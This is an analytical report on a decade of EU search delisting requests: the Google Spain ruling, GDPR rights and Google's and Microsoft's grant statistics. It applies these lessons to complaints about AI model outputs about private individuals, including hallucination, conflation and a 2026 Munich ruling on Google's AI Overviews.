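# What a decade of search delisting requests implies for handling AI model outputs about private individuals

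## How search delisting works, and how a model comes to make claims about a person

Search delisting removes a web page from the results a search engine shows for a person's name. The page stays online and can still appear in searches for other words. People in Europe have had a right to ask for this since 13 May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). People send their requests first to the search engine's operator, and Google alone had received more than 1.7 million requests by February 2025.

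Since late 2022, chatbots have also been answering questions about people. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. When someone asks "Who is X?", it writes its own answer instead of listing pages as a search engine would. Some of these answers contain false or unwelcome statements about private individuals, people with no public office and no significant role in public life. The companies that operate AI services therefore face complaints much like those that search engines have handled for over a decade. How similar the two cases are depends on what the 2014 judgment requires of a search engine and on what a model does when someone types in a name.

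### The Google Spain judgment

In March 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. A Google search for his name returned links to two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* from early 1998. The pages announced a real-estate auction, part of proceedings to recover his social security debts. He argued that the proceedings had ended years before and that references to them were now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop showing the links.

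The AEPD refused the first demand because *La Vanguardia* had published the notice lawfully, on the order of the Ministry of Labour, to attract as many bidders as possible. It granted the second demand. Google challenged the decision before Spain's National High Court, which referred the questions of EU law to the CJEU.

The Court held that the operator of a search engine is a "controller", the legal term for whoever determines the purposes and means of handling personal data, because it decides why and how the search engine collects, stores, ranks and displays information. Google had argued that a search engine handles everything on the web without picking out personal data, and that its operator neither knows of such data nor controls them. The Court also rejected Google's argument that anyone who wants information removed should go to the publisher, who put it there and can judge whether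 it is lawful. It pointed out that copies spread easily from site to site and that some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law. It added that a newspaper may have a journalistic exemption that a search engine lacks, so a person can have a good claim against the search engine even without one against the newspaper.

What troubled the Court was the search on a name. It gives any internet user "a structured overview" of what the web holds about someone, from which the user can build a more or less detailed profile. Without the search engine, nobody could have connected those scattered facts, or only with great difficulty. The remedy fits that worry and goes no further: the operator must take the link out of the results for searches on the person's name. In practice, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company's public record of these requests,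 it does so across all its European results and uses location signals to restrict access from the requester's own country. (The requester is the person who asks, or whoever files on that person's behalf.)

Under the Court's ruling, information qualifies for delisting if it is inaccurate, "inadequate, irrelevant or excessive" for the purpose of the processing, out of date, or kept longer than necessary. Even the lawful handling of accurate data can become unlawful as the years pass. The requester need not show that the link does any harm. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through a name search, unless there are particular reasons to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life. Costeja González's notice was sensitive and sixteen years old, and the CJEU held that he could have the links removed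 unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in keeping them.

The case concerned a true statement, which is easy to forget because people so often quote the word "inaccurate" from that list. Nobody disputed that the auction notice was genuine, so the Court had little reason to work out how an operator should establish that something is false. That question comes up constantly with AI models.

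### The rules that operators now apply

The Court was interpreting a 1995 directive. The directive's successor, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and defines a controller in nearly the same words. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition does not require the information to be true, so it appears to include a false sentence about a named person.

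Two provisions of the European Union's regulation deal with inaccurate data. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data count as inaccurate depends on the purpose for which the controller uses them. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, which lets them have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a supplementary statement. Under Article 18, they can also ask the controller to restrict use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy.

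Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, which its heading also calls the "right to be forgotten". The right applies on listed grounds, including that the controller no longer needs the data or has handled them unlawfully. It does not apply to the extent that the controller needs the data "for exercising the right of freedom of expression and information", and most arguments about the public interest rely on that exception. Article 21 gives people a right to object when a controller relies on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis for using their data. The person must object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's rights. Under the 1995 directive, the person objecting had to have the compelling grounds, so a requester today starts from a somewhat better position than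 Costeja González did.

The text may still change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection law. The position keeps the current definition of personal data but would make it easier for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members settle their own position.

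### How a model answers "Who is X?" from its weights

Developers train a model on text, most of it from the open web. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* explains that developers' bots download whatever they can reach on news sites, blogs and social media, including personal details. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. The finished model consists of these numbers and doesn't store the documents themselves, though it can sometimes reproduce a passage from training word for word.

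Suppose a user asks "Who is X?" and the service doesn't look anything up. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, usually at random but favoring more probable tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The software has no file on X to consult.

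Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, contrasts how a model stores information with how a search engine's index does. The index maps words to particular documents, so an operator can delete the entry that ties a name to a page. A model spreads what it has learned across its weights, with no link back to the source text. To find out what a model holds about a person, Staufer built sentences such as "X's profession is biologist", swapped in false alternatives, and measured whether the model rated the true version most probable. Across 200 people and 15 models, the amount a model had retained rose with the person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. The facts came from Wikidata, a public knowledge base in which few private individuals have an entry, so the test covers them only indirectly. The trend is still bad for them because, as Staufer notes, a model with little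 context to tell one person from another may supply false attributes.

Regulators disagree on whether a model's weights count as personal data. Staufer reports that the Hamburg and Danish authorities think they do not, because a model learns statistical relations between tokens. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, holds that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. If the Hamburg authority is right, a person's rights apply to the model's outputs and training text but not to its weights.

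In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examine why a model produces a wrong fact when it could produce "I don't know". They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Three other chatbots, none of them searching the web, each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Better models have replaced these ones from May 2025, but the explanation does not depend on the design of any particular model.

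Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with sorting a pile of them, half true and half random errors. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it would missort the pile, less some correction terms that are usually small. A model sorts spellings well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so a model cannot work out which of 365 dates is right for a person if the training text did not firmly establish it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most of the tests that developers compete on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

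A private individual's employer, home town or past dispute very often appears in the training text once or not at all. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the people with the least published about them, who also have the least on the web to contradict a false answer.

### Retrieval, and why the answer changes

Many services now search before they answer, a step called retrieval. The software sends a query to a search engine or database and adds passages from the resulting pages to the model's input, along with the question. The model still composes its reply token by token, but the passages change the probabilities, and the service may attach links. Retrieval helps with facts that the weights never held, but the answer is still not a quotation. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traced models' false statements to their sources, includes among those sources inferences that the supplied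 text does not support. If the search returns pages about two people with the same name, the model may also describe them as one person.

A user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. The obvious reason is that the software selects tokens at random, which an operator can prevent by having it always take the likeliest token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers vary even then. In one experiment reported in slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with random selection turned off produced 80 different texts. A passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison gives the changing load on the servers as the main cause. Load determines how many users' requests the machines compute together, which alters the rounding of very small numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources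 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents how a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different answer. With modified code, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, so operators could remove this source of variation.

Other sources of variation would remain. A change in wording or language can alter the result, as can a new version of the model or a new web page. Feynman is also an easier case than a person about whom the weights hold almost nothing. For such a person, many continuations are nearly equally likely, and a small change may be enough to alter the substance of the answer as well as its phrasing.

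### What a person may object to

Joris Velmaat, an invented example, runs a small plumbing firm in Ghent. A model might state that a customer is suing his firm over a flooded cellar, which is true and current, though Velmaat would prefer that nobody read it. Or it might state that he went bankrupt in 2003, which is true but old, and he has long since paid his debts. A true remark about his health would also belong in this second category, because it is intrusive. The CJEU considered a case of this second kind in 2014.

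The model might also state that Velmaat went to prison for fraud, when it was a namesake in Antwerp who did. This is a conflation, which attaches true facts about one person to another. Or the model might state that he lost his gas fitter's licence after an explosion in 2019, when there was no explosion and no page mentions one. This is a fabrication, a statement that no source supports, usually called a "hallucination".

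Velmaat himself may be unable to tell a conflation from a fabrication, because he sees a false sentence and has never heard of the man in Antwerp. *HALoGEN* separates cases in which the training text contained the right fact, cases in which it contained a wrong fact or one that misleads out of context, and cases in which it contained neither. Telling these apart requires access to the training text, which a requester does not have. The second group includes cases in which the model faithfully repeated somebody else's mistake. These are closer to ordinary delisting, since a page is at fault and inaccuracy was on the Court's list from the start.

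A person requesting delisting can paste the link's URL into a form, and the operator can remove that entry without changing the rest of the index. A statement that a model generates from its weights has no URL, and whatever the operator does about it may affect other answers, including answers about the namesake.

A linked page usually also has an author, or at least a publisher, who chose the words and can correct or defend them. The CJEU could treat the search engine's part as an addition to the newspaper's, and could order the link removed knowing that the notice would stay in the archive. A fabricated sentence has no archived source. If it is false, the public loses nothing when the operator suppresses it, but if the operator is mistaken and it is true, there may be no obvious page where a reader could still find it. An answer from retrieval falls somewhere in between, because the pages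 it cites have authors even where the sentence summarizing them has none.

A model's answer can also change each time someone asks the same question. When Costeja González complained, he, Google and the AEPD could all read the same notice from 1998. If Velmaat or the employee reviewing his complaint asks his question again a minute later, the answer may not mention an explosion.

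## What the request record shows: volumes, requesters and grant rates

A delisting request lists one or more web addresses (URLs), and the operator decides on each one separately. The URLs and decisions are easy to count, and Google and Microsoft have published their counts for years. These counts are the best available evidence of who makes requests, what they want hidden and how often they succeed.

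### Volumes since 2014

By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 URLs. It had delisted 3,028,798 of these URLs and refused 2,876,931. Its grant rate, the share of decided URLs that it delisted, was 51.3%.

Delistings and refusals total about 5.9 million, so some 900,000 URLs had no decision. Google leaves these out of the rate because they are awaiting review or need more information from the requester. That is more than a year's intake at the pace of early 2025, too many for an ordinary queue, so most probably come from requests that people filled in wrongly and never completed. If these URLs count as failures, Google had delisted 44.5% of all the URLs people submitted.

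The weekly figures show that demand has both fallen and risen. Google received about 189,000 requests in the last seven months of 2014, many of them no doubt from people who had been waiting for such a right. It received about 162,000 in 2015, 119,000 in 2019, 179,000 in 2021 and 177,000 in 2024. Requests rose by about half from 2019 to 2024, but 2019 was the lowest full year in the series, and the 2024 total was only 9% above that of 2015.

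The growth since then looks more substantial. Google received 246,600 requests for 729,000 URLs between January and mid-October 2026, according to Google data cited in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026). That is already more requests than in any full year up to 2024, and at the same pace the year would end above 300,000. The average request has shrunk from 4.6 URLs in 2024 to about 3. That would happen if more people were asking on their own behalf, with a link or two each, but the totals alone cannot confirm it.

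Press reports sometimes confuse requests with URLs. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that Poles made nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from roughly 13,800 in 2024. The later article in Rzeczpospolita makes clear that these figures count URLs, and puts the 2025 figure at about 23,400. Poles made 4,800 actual requests from January to mid-October 2026. The number of URLs in those requests rose from 1,159 in July to 2,056 in September, which brought it back close to the 2025 average of about 1,950 a month. The newspaper links the rise to businessman Rafał Brzoska's campaign against deepfake advertisements.

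Google has also revised its own totals. Its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that the company stopped counting spam requests in 2017 and corrected an error in December 2019, which took 65,063 URLs off the total. Small differences between figures published at different times therefore matter little.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gets far fewer requests than Google. According to Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests*, the company had handled 113,763 requests covering 374,766 URLs by 30 June 2026, and had accepted 51% of the URLs. A small number of the requests came from Russia, which has a similar law with different criteria. Microsoft's acceptance rate is close to Google's 51.3%, but this is weak evidence that the two companies apply the same standard, because very different decisions on different pages can average out to the same figure. In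 the first half of 2026, for example, Microsoft accepted 45% of URLs overall, but 56% of those from the United Kingdom, which supplied nearly half of the total, and 36% of those from all other countries combined.

### Who asks

Google did not at first publish what kinds of people made requests. In July 2015 The Guardian found category data on more than 220,000 requests in the source code of archived versions of Google's transparency report. Davidson (2015), in *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*, reported that over 95% of these requests came from ordinary people rather than politicians, public figures or criminals. Google confirmed that the data were authentic but said they came from a test it had abandoned because they were not reliable enough to publish.

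Four years later, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) gave a much fuller account. Its twenty authors, who all worked at Google, analysed the European requests that the company had decided between 30 May 2014 and 31 May 2019, which covered 3,231,694 URLs from 502,648 requesters. They had the date, the requester's country and the decision for each URL. From 22 January 2016, the reviewers who decided the requests also labelled each URL by the kind of site, the kind of information the page held about the requester, and the kind of person asking. The overall grant rate of 44.5% therefore covers five years, while the breakdowns by label cover a little over three.

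Bertram and colleagues give these results by type of requester:

| Requester | Share of requested URLs | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politician or government official | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Company | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Person filing for someone who has died | 0.4% | 24.3% |

Most of this follows from the law. The 2014 judgment singled out a person's role in public life as a reason to keep a link, and politicians have a low grant rate. Companies have no requests granted because the right belongs to natural persons. The grant rates for private individuals and for public figures outside government differ by only about nine percentage points, perhaps because some information about public figures, such as an actor's home address, is still private.

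Reviewers use the label "private individual" when no other fits. It covers a convicted fraudster and a plumber with an online reputation, as long as neither is well known. This probably explains part of the difference from the leaked figure of 95%, which excluded criminals as a separate group. The unit of counting also matters, because the 84.3% is a share of URLs and private individuals tend to list fewer URLs per request. They account for 90.7% of requests in Google's later figures, which run from January 2016 to February 2025.

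### What they ask about, and how much of it needs weighing

The content of the page affects the outcome of a request far more than the type of requester does. The first two columns of figures below come from Bertram and colleagues, who left out URLs that requesters had filed incorrectly. Multiplying the two columns gives the approximate number of delistings in each category, which is then used to calculate the category's share of all delistings.

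| What the page contains | URLs requested | Grant rate | URLs delisted (approx.) | Share of delistings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's name not found | 278,087 | 100.0% | 278,100 | 36.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% | 159,600 | 20.8% |
| Personal information | 106,996 | 96.8% | 103,600 | 13.5% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% | 68,700 | 8.9% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% | 57,500 | 7.5% |
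| Written by the requester | 127,130 | 34.4% | 43,700 | 5.7% |
| Sensitive personal information | 34,530 | 92.6% | 32,000 | 4.2% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% | 22,500 | 2.9% |
| Political | 48,784 | 3.4% | 1,700 | 0.2% |

The largest group of delistings, about 36%, is pages that do not mention the requester. The name may have since disappeared from the page or may appear only in its URL, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*. These cases do not require a balancing test, which weighs a person's privacy and reputation against the public's interest in the information, because the public has no interest in reaching such a page through that person's name.

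The next two categories are personal information, such as a home address or phone number, and sensitive information, such as a medical condition or sexual orientation. Reviewers occasionally found a public interest in these pages, but they delisted well over 90% of them. These two categories and the pages without the name together made up about 54% of Google's delistings, and Google granted nearly all requests in all three.

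The delisting totals in the paper's tables do not quite match, which affects this calculation. The content table accounts for about 767,000 delistings, while the tables by requester and by site each imply around 850,000. Leaving out misfiled URLs should not explain the gap, because reviewers had refused to delist them. If all the missing delistings belonged in other categories, the two shares would fall to about 33% and 49%, but the general conclusion would still hold.

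The difficult decisions are mostly about crime, working life and politics. Four categories (professional information, professional wrongdoing, crime and political content) made up 44% of the correctly filed URLs but three-quarters of all refusals. Reviewers delisted about a quarter of the URLs in these categories. Crime is the least predictable of the four. Reviewers delisted 48.2% of crime URLs, so knowing only that a page concerns someone's conviction or acquittal gives almost no idea of the result, which must depend on details such as the age and seriousness of the offence.

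Google delists pages about professional wrongdoing, meaning crimes and court cases connected with a person's work, at a much lower rate than pages about other crime. Ordinary professional information is nearly as hard to remove, mainly because it often concerns the requester's current job and customers may want to know it. Joris Velmaat, the invented plumber from Ghent, would count as a private individual, a group with a 46.5% success rate. But if he asked Google to delist a page about his firm's 2003 bankruptcy, reviewers would probably classify it as professional information, where about one URL in five is delisted. The age of the bankruptcy would help him, though the published figures do not separate old pages from new ones.

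Grant rates also varied by the kind of site. Reviewers delisted 52.8% of directory pages overall, against 34.5% of news pages and 19.1% of government pages. Rates varied widely among directories, too. Over the full five years, the grant rate was 80.5% for 118712.fr, a French directory of people and businesses, and 22.1% for Societe.com, a French directory of companies. Bertram and colleagues attribute such differences to the kind of information on the page, with requests succeeding less often for professional directories than for personal ones.

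Bertram and colleagues write in their abstract that 17% of removals relate to the requester's legal history. In their content table, however, crime and professional wrongdoing account for 17% of the URLs people *requested* to have delisted. They account for about 10% of the URLs that were delisted, because reviewers refused so many of these requests.

### Why countries differ

France, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for half of all requested URLs in the five years to May 2019. Their large populations explain only part of this. Bertram and colleagues found about 12 requested URLs per thousand internet users in France and 7 in Germany and the United Kingdom.

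The kinds of sites people wanted delisted also varied by country. News sites made up 33.0% of requested URLs in Italy and 26.2% in the United Kingdom, but only 12.1% in France and 10.5% in Germany. Bertram and colleagues attribute this to newspapers in Italy and Britain more often naming the people in crime stories, which French and German papers tend not to do. In France, directories accounted for 26.1%. Government pages reached 10.4% in Spain and no more than 2.2% in the other four countries, probably because Spanish law requires the state to publish pardons and certain notices to people it cannot reach. Costeja González's auction notice, which a newspaper published on a ministry's order, was similar.

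Grant rates ranged from 25% to 53% by country, and the mix of sites does not seem to explain much of that range. If reviewers everywhere had delisted the same share of pages from each kind of site (34.5% of news pages, 52.8% of directory pages and so on), the sites people complained about in each country would have led to grant rates between 43% and 44% in Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, and between 47% and 48% in France and Germany. The rates in these five countries, the largest, would have differed by only about four points.

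The wider range includes small countries, where a few requesters can change the figure a lot. Still, the type of site cannot explain all of the variation. Other causes could include what the pages say, national law on old convictions, the quality of the requests or the habits of the reviewers, but the published tables do not separate these. The variation in Microsoft's figures is even harder to explain because it appears between large countries. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft accepted 56% of British URLs and 22% of German ones.

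Requests also come unevenly from the people who might have reason to make them. *Which countries exercise the "right to be forgotten" the most?*, by the privacy software company Surfshark, combines Google's and Microsoft's figures for 2022. Swedes and the French filed about 7 requests per 10,000 people, while Bulgarians, Hungarians, Romanians, Czechs and Slovaks filed fewer than one. Surfshark suspects that people in countries with low rates are less aware of the right. That is plausible, although Sweden also has websites that publish residents' personal details, which gives Swedes more to complain about.

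### Bulk requesters

About three-quarters of the half a million requesters listed five URLs or fewer. But the 1,000 most active, 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16.3% of the URLs requested and 23.4% of those delisted. Bertram and colleagues describe them as mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, along with some people who have a large online presence. The most active requester asked for 8,222 URLs to be delisted.

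Google delisted 44.5% of about 3.23 million URLs, or roughly 1.44 million. The top 1,000 requesters obtained 23.4% of those delistings, about 337,000, from about 527,000 requested URLs, which works out to a grant rate of 64%. Everyone else obtained about 1.10 million from 2.70 million, or 41%. The pattern predates 2019. In an earlier version of the study, which Search Engine Land reported, the top 1,000 requesters made 14.6% of requests and obtained 20.8% of delistings, nearly the same ratio.

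Filing mistakes, rather than favouritism towards people who can afford a lawyer, could explain most of the 23-point gap in grant rates between the top 1,000 requesters and everyone else. Reviewers rejected 25.8% of the URLs filed from 2016 onwards because of the requester's own mistakes, such as an incomplete URL, and a law firm should rarely make those. If, as an extreme case, the top 1,000 made no mistakes, then mistakes would account for about 31% of everyone else's URLs. Everyone else's grant rate on correctly filed URLs would be about 59%, and the gap would shrink to five points.

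That shows clerical errors could account for most of the difference, but it isn't an estimate, because the share of mistakes and the shares of the top 1,000 come from different periods, and even law firms get some URLs wrong. Professionals can also turn away weak cases before they reach Google. And a single strong case can count hundreds of times if hundreds of sites carry copies of the same page.

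Some people who file many requests have few of them granted. Bertram and colleagues attribute the low grant rate for certain adult websites to a small number of requesters who filed most of the requests while still working as adult performers. Testing for favouritism would require comparing requests about similar pages, some filed by a law firm and others by the person concerned, and Google has not published the data needed to do this. Even if reviewers treat everyone alike, ordinary people may be at a disadvantage, because those who cannot afford help may fill in the form incorrectly and fail to get the link removed.

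### Whether Google delists more than it used to

Google's published grant rate rose from 42% in November 2015 (Fortune, 2015) to 43.4% in February 2018 (Fortune, 2018), 44.5% in May 2019 (Bertram and colleagues) and 51.3% in February 2025. Because each figure covers all decisions to date, Google must have granted a larger share of recent requests than of earlier ones. Subtracting the 2019 totals from the 2025 totals leaves about 2.67 million decisions and 1.59 million delistings, a grant rate of about 59%.

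Much of this rise may come from a change in counting rather than a change of attitude. In 2019 Google had decided practically every URL it had received, and misfiled ones counted as refusals. Almost all of the 900,000 undecided URLs have accumulated since then, and they make up about a quarter of the URLs requested in that time. Reviewers used to reject about the same share for filing mistakes. If Google now treats such requests as needing more information, they no longer count towards the grant rate. The earlier rate should then leave out misfiled URLs too, which would make the rise from 55% before mid-2019 to 59%.

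A change in what people complain about could explain a small rise like that. Four of the ten sites with the most URLs delisted by Google as of February 2025 are Swedish, and none of the four was among the twenty sites people had complained about most often by 2019. The first on the list, Mrkoll, publishes personal information about people in Sweden. Google had delisted about 75% of the URLs that people asked it to delist from these four sites.

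Grant rates have risen for some subjects, which may reflect more generous decisions, changes in how requests are categorized, or both. According to Surfshark, 61% of crime URLs and about a fifth of political URLs had been granted by the end of 2022, compared with 48.2% and 3.4% in the 2019 study. Google now has separate categories for recent content and official publications, which the study did not have. Pages of both kinds are presumably harder to get delisted, so moving them out of "crime" would raise that category's grant rate even if reviewers decided as before.

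Google has also changed how it decides requests. Bertram and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the process involved no automation. Google now says that software sorts the requests first and decides some of the straightforward ones. It gives no figures for how many the software decides or how those decisions compare with the reviewers'.

### What a grant rate leaves out

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the company that made them. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce their work, because publishing the URLs and the reasons for each decision would expose the people who had asked for privacy. That reason is fair, but readers still cannot check any of the labels.

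The same reviewers also applied the labels while deciding the requests, so the label and the decision are not independent. A page about a doctor's suspension might count as professional information, professional wrongdoing or crime, and a reviewer already inclined to keep the link may choose the label that supports keeping it. The study does not report having a second person label the same pages, so we don't know how often two reviewers would agree. The gap between 97% for personal information and 3% for political content is too large for reviewers' choice of labels to explain, but we can be less sure of the gap between 48.2% for crime and 19.5% for professional wrongdoing.

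Grant rates also cover only the people who made requests. They exclude people who do not know about the right, have never searched for their own name, or decided against sending Google an identity document. The very low number of requests from some countries suggests that there are many such people, but it does not show whether their cases are stronger or weaker than those Google received.

A high or low grant rate doesn't show whether the decisions were right. An operator could reach 50% by deciding at random. In one case Google delisted 150 URLs because of an acquittal document that turned out to be forged, and those links counted as successes in the statistics until the forgery was discovered. Refusals can also be wrong, or correct but poorly explained, and Google's statistics don't measure the quality of its explanations. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul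 'right to be forgotten' process*, an Italian court gave Google until 15 November to change how it handles requests, having found its answers too standardised and automated to satisfy the rights to erasure and objection.

### What AI operators can expect from the search record

An AI operator that opened a complaints channel could reasonably expect most complaints to come from private individuals. Many should be easy to decide once the facts are clear. If a chatbot gives out a private individual's home address or medical history, a decade of search decisions suggests that the operator should nearly always grant the complaint, and it could settle such cases under a simple rule. It could then keep its most experienced reviewers for cases about crime and working life, where search reviewers have refused most requests and the result depends on the details.

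Those reviewers would need local knowledge. Bertram and colleagues found that, for 28 of the 30 European news sites that people most often complained about, at least 87% of the URLs came from requesters in the site's own country. A Spanish official notice or a British "spent" conviction, which the law treats as over, means little to someone who does not know the legal system behind it. The subject matter may also differ by country. If Italian and British newspapers name more people in crime stories, models trained on those stories may make more statements about crimes by named Italians and Britons. This is a guess from the search data, and it should be checked before anyone plans staffing around it.

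Reviewers granted 100% of requests about pages on which they could not find the requester's name. In these cases a search engine had connected a person with a page that did not mention them, or no longer did. They are the nearest thing in the search record to a conflation or fabrication by a model, because the connection between the name and the content was itself wrong. They were also the easiest cases to decide, because a reviewer could open the page and look for the name. A reviewer cannot check a statement that a model generated from its weights in this way, so the equivalent cases for models could be among the most laborious.

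Complaints about model outputs will also be harder to count. Velmaat may find the same false story about a gas explosion in answers to twenty differently worded questions. An operator could record that as one complaint or as twenty, and a reputation management agency could easily file two hundred. In Google's figures, one law firm that files many requests can already count as much as thousands of people with one link each. A grant rate based on prompts would increase this distortion, so an operator would do better to count people and distinct claims.

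The search record is little help in predicting how many complaints to prepare for. People who search their own names see roughly the same links that others see, but they may never learn of a false statement a chatbot makes about them to a stranger. Request numbers can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to individual requesters. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, 80% of the directory sites that people had previously complained about received no further requests. Bertram and colleagues checked 500 of the most requested of these sites and found only 54.6% still online. A new version of a model could similarly eliminate or create a whole class of complaints.

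The most serious gap is that Google's labels show what a page is about, but not whether the requester called it false or whether the reviewer agreed. Inaccuracy has been a ground for delisting since 2014, yet the published figures include no grant rate for it, and Google would count a complaint about a fabricated conviction under "crime", along with complaints about real ones. According to Polskie Radio, most Polish requests concern links to false content, but this can't be checked against Google's categories.

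## Who is answerable for a link and for a generated statement

Someone who wants a newspaper article out of the results for their name can turn to the newspaper or the search engine that lists it. A false sentence in a chatbot's answer may have no writer outside the company that runs the chatbot. That company can wait for complaints, as search engines do, if the law treats it as a go-between for other people's words, but if the law treats it as the author, the wrong has already happened by the time anyone complains.

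### Search engines and other people's pages

A search engine's operator is a controller for its list of results, so it has its own duties under data protection law. In 2014 the CJEU limited those duties to what an operator is able to do. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the court applied that limit to sensitive data, such as data about health and criminal convictions. The legal restrictions on handling such data apply to an operator only when it reviews a link after someone asks for its removal. Otherwise, it would have to check every web page for such data before listing it.

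Defamation law usually holds the operator even less responsible. German law distinguishes a direct infringer, whose own conduct violates someone's rights, from an indirect one, who only contributes to the violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that a search engine listing other people's pages is an indirect infringer and becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest violation.

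In 2018, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, explained why a search engine operator has to act only when it receives a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages before listing them would threaten the whole business. An operator also has no dealings with the people who wrote the pages, so it is badly placed to find out what happened.

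The same court had already ruled in 2013 on autocomplete, which suggests further words as a user types a name and is closer to an AI answer. It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program connects the name and the word. It also held that Google was liable only once it knew of a violation, so Google did not have to check the suggestions in advance.

### The Munich ruling of 28 May 2026

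Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, with links to web pages. In January 2026, two companies in a Munich publishing group found false claims about themselves in these summaries. One runs an online shop for the group's imprints, and the other publishes books and magazines under the GeraMond name. The claims appeared in searches for the shop's name plus "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

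The first overview opened with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid identification, and it ended with advice for customers. A second overview, six days later, added a claim about unexpected bills after phone calls that had never taken place. Both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The model had confused them with the company that the warning was about.

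The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, where they filed the complaint again. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were correct and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

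Munich Regional Court I (2026) nevertheless granted an injunction in case 26 O 869/26. It barred Google from repeating eight claims about one company and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court did not limit the order to Germany.

The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, which made Google a direct infringer. An overview answers the user's question in its own words and under its own headings, and Google alone controls the algorithms that produce it. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the dubious company, so the connection could only be Google's own statement.

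Google could not rely on the reasons for protecting search engines either. An operator that summarizes web pages can check the summary against those pages without contacting anyone who wrote them. People can also navigate the internet through ordinary links, without AI Overviews. The court did not apply the autocomplete ruling, because autocomplete only suggests a question, while an overview gives an answer. Google also could not use the exemption for hosting companies in the EU's Digital Services Act, because it had not merely stored somebody else's text.

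At the hearing, Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if the listener could have refuted it with some research. German press law already applies this principle to people who read only the front page, so a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful whatever the article inside adds. An overview also makes sense by itself, and the court found nothing in the text to suggest that it might be unreliable. The feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites studies which found that barely 1% of users click a source from an overview.

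The court also saw a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the law firm, whose article was about someone else. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, it could leave up any false statement that took some work to disprove, and the publishers would have no one to hold responsible.

The judgment also required Google to prove the truth of factual claims that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, and complaints by unknown users on review sites were not enough. For the milder claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, the burden of proof stayed with them, and they lost because they had offered no evidence that it was false.

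The other is about free speech. The court classified the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly when a person expresses it. It gave this one less weight because it was "the result of an algorithm" rather than a person's view, and because it rested on a false fact. Google is therefore liable as an author but has weaker free speech protection than a human author would. A higher court may find that combination hard to defend, although the false factual basis would probably have been enough to decide this case.

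Munich Regional Court I also decided less about notice than the headlines suggested. It did not need to decide whether an operator has to check an overview only after someone points out a possible violation, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It clearly rejected only the additional requirement that the violation be obvious.

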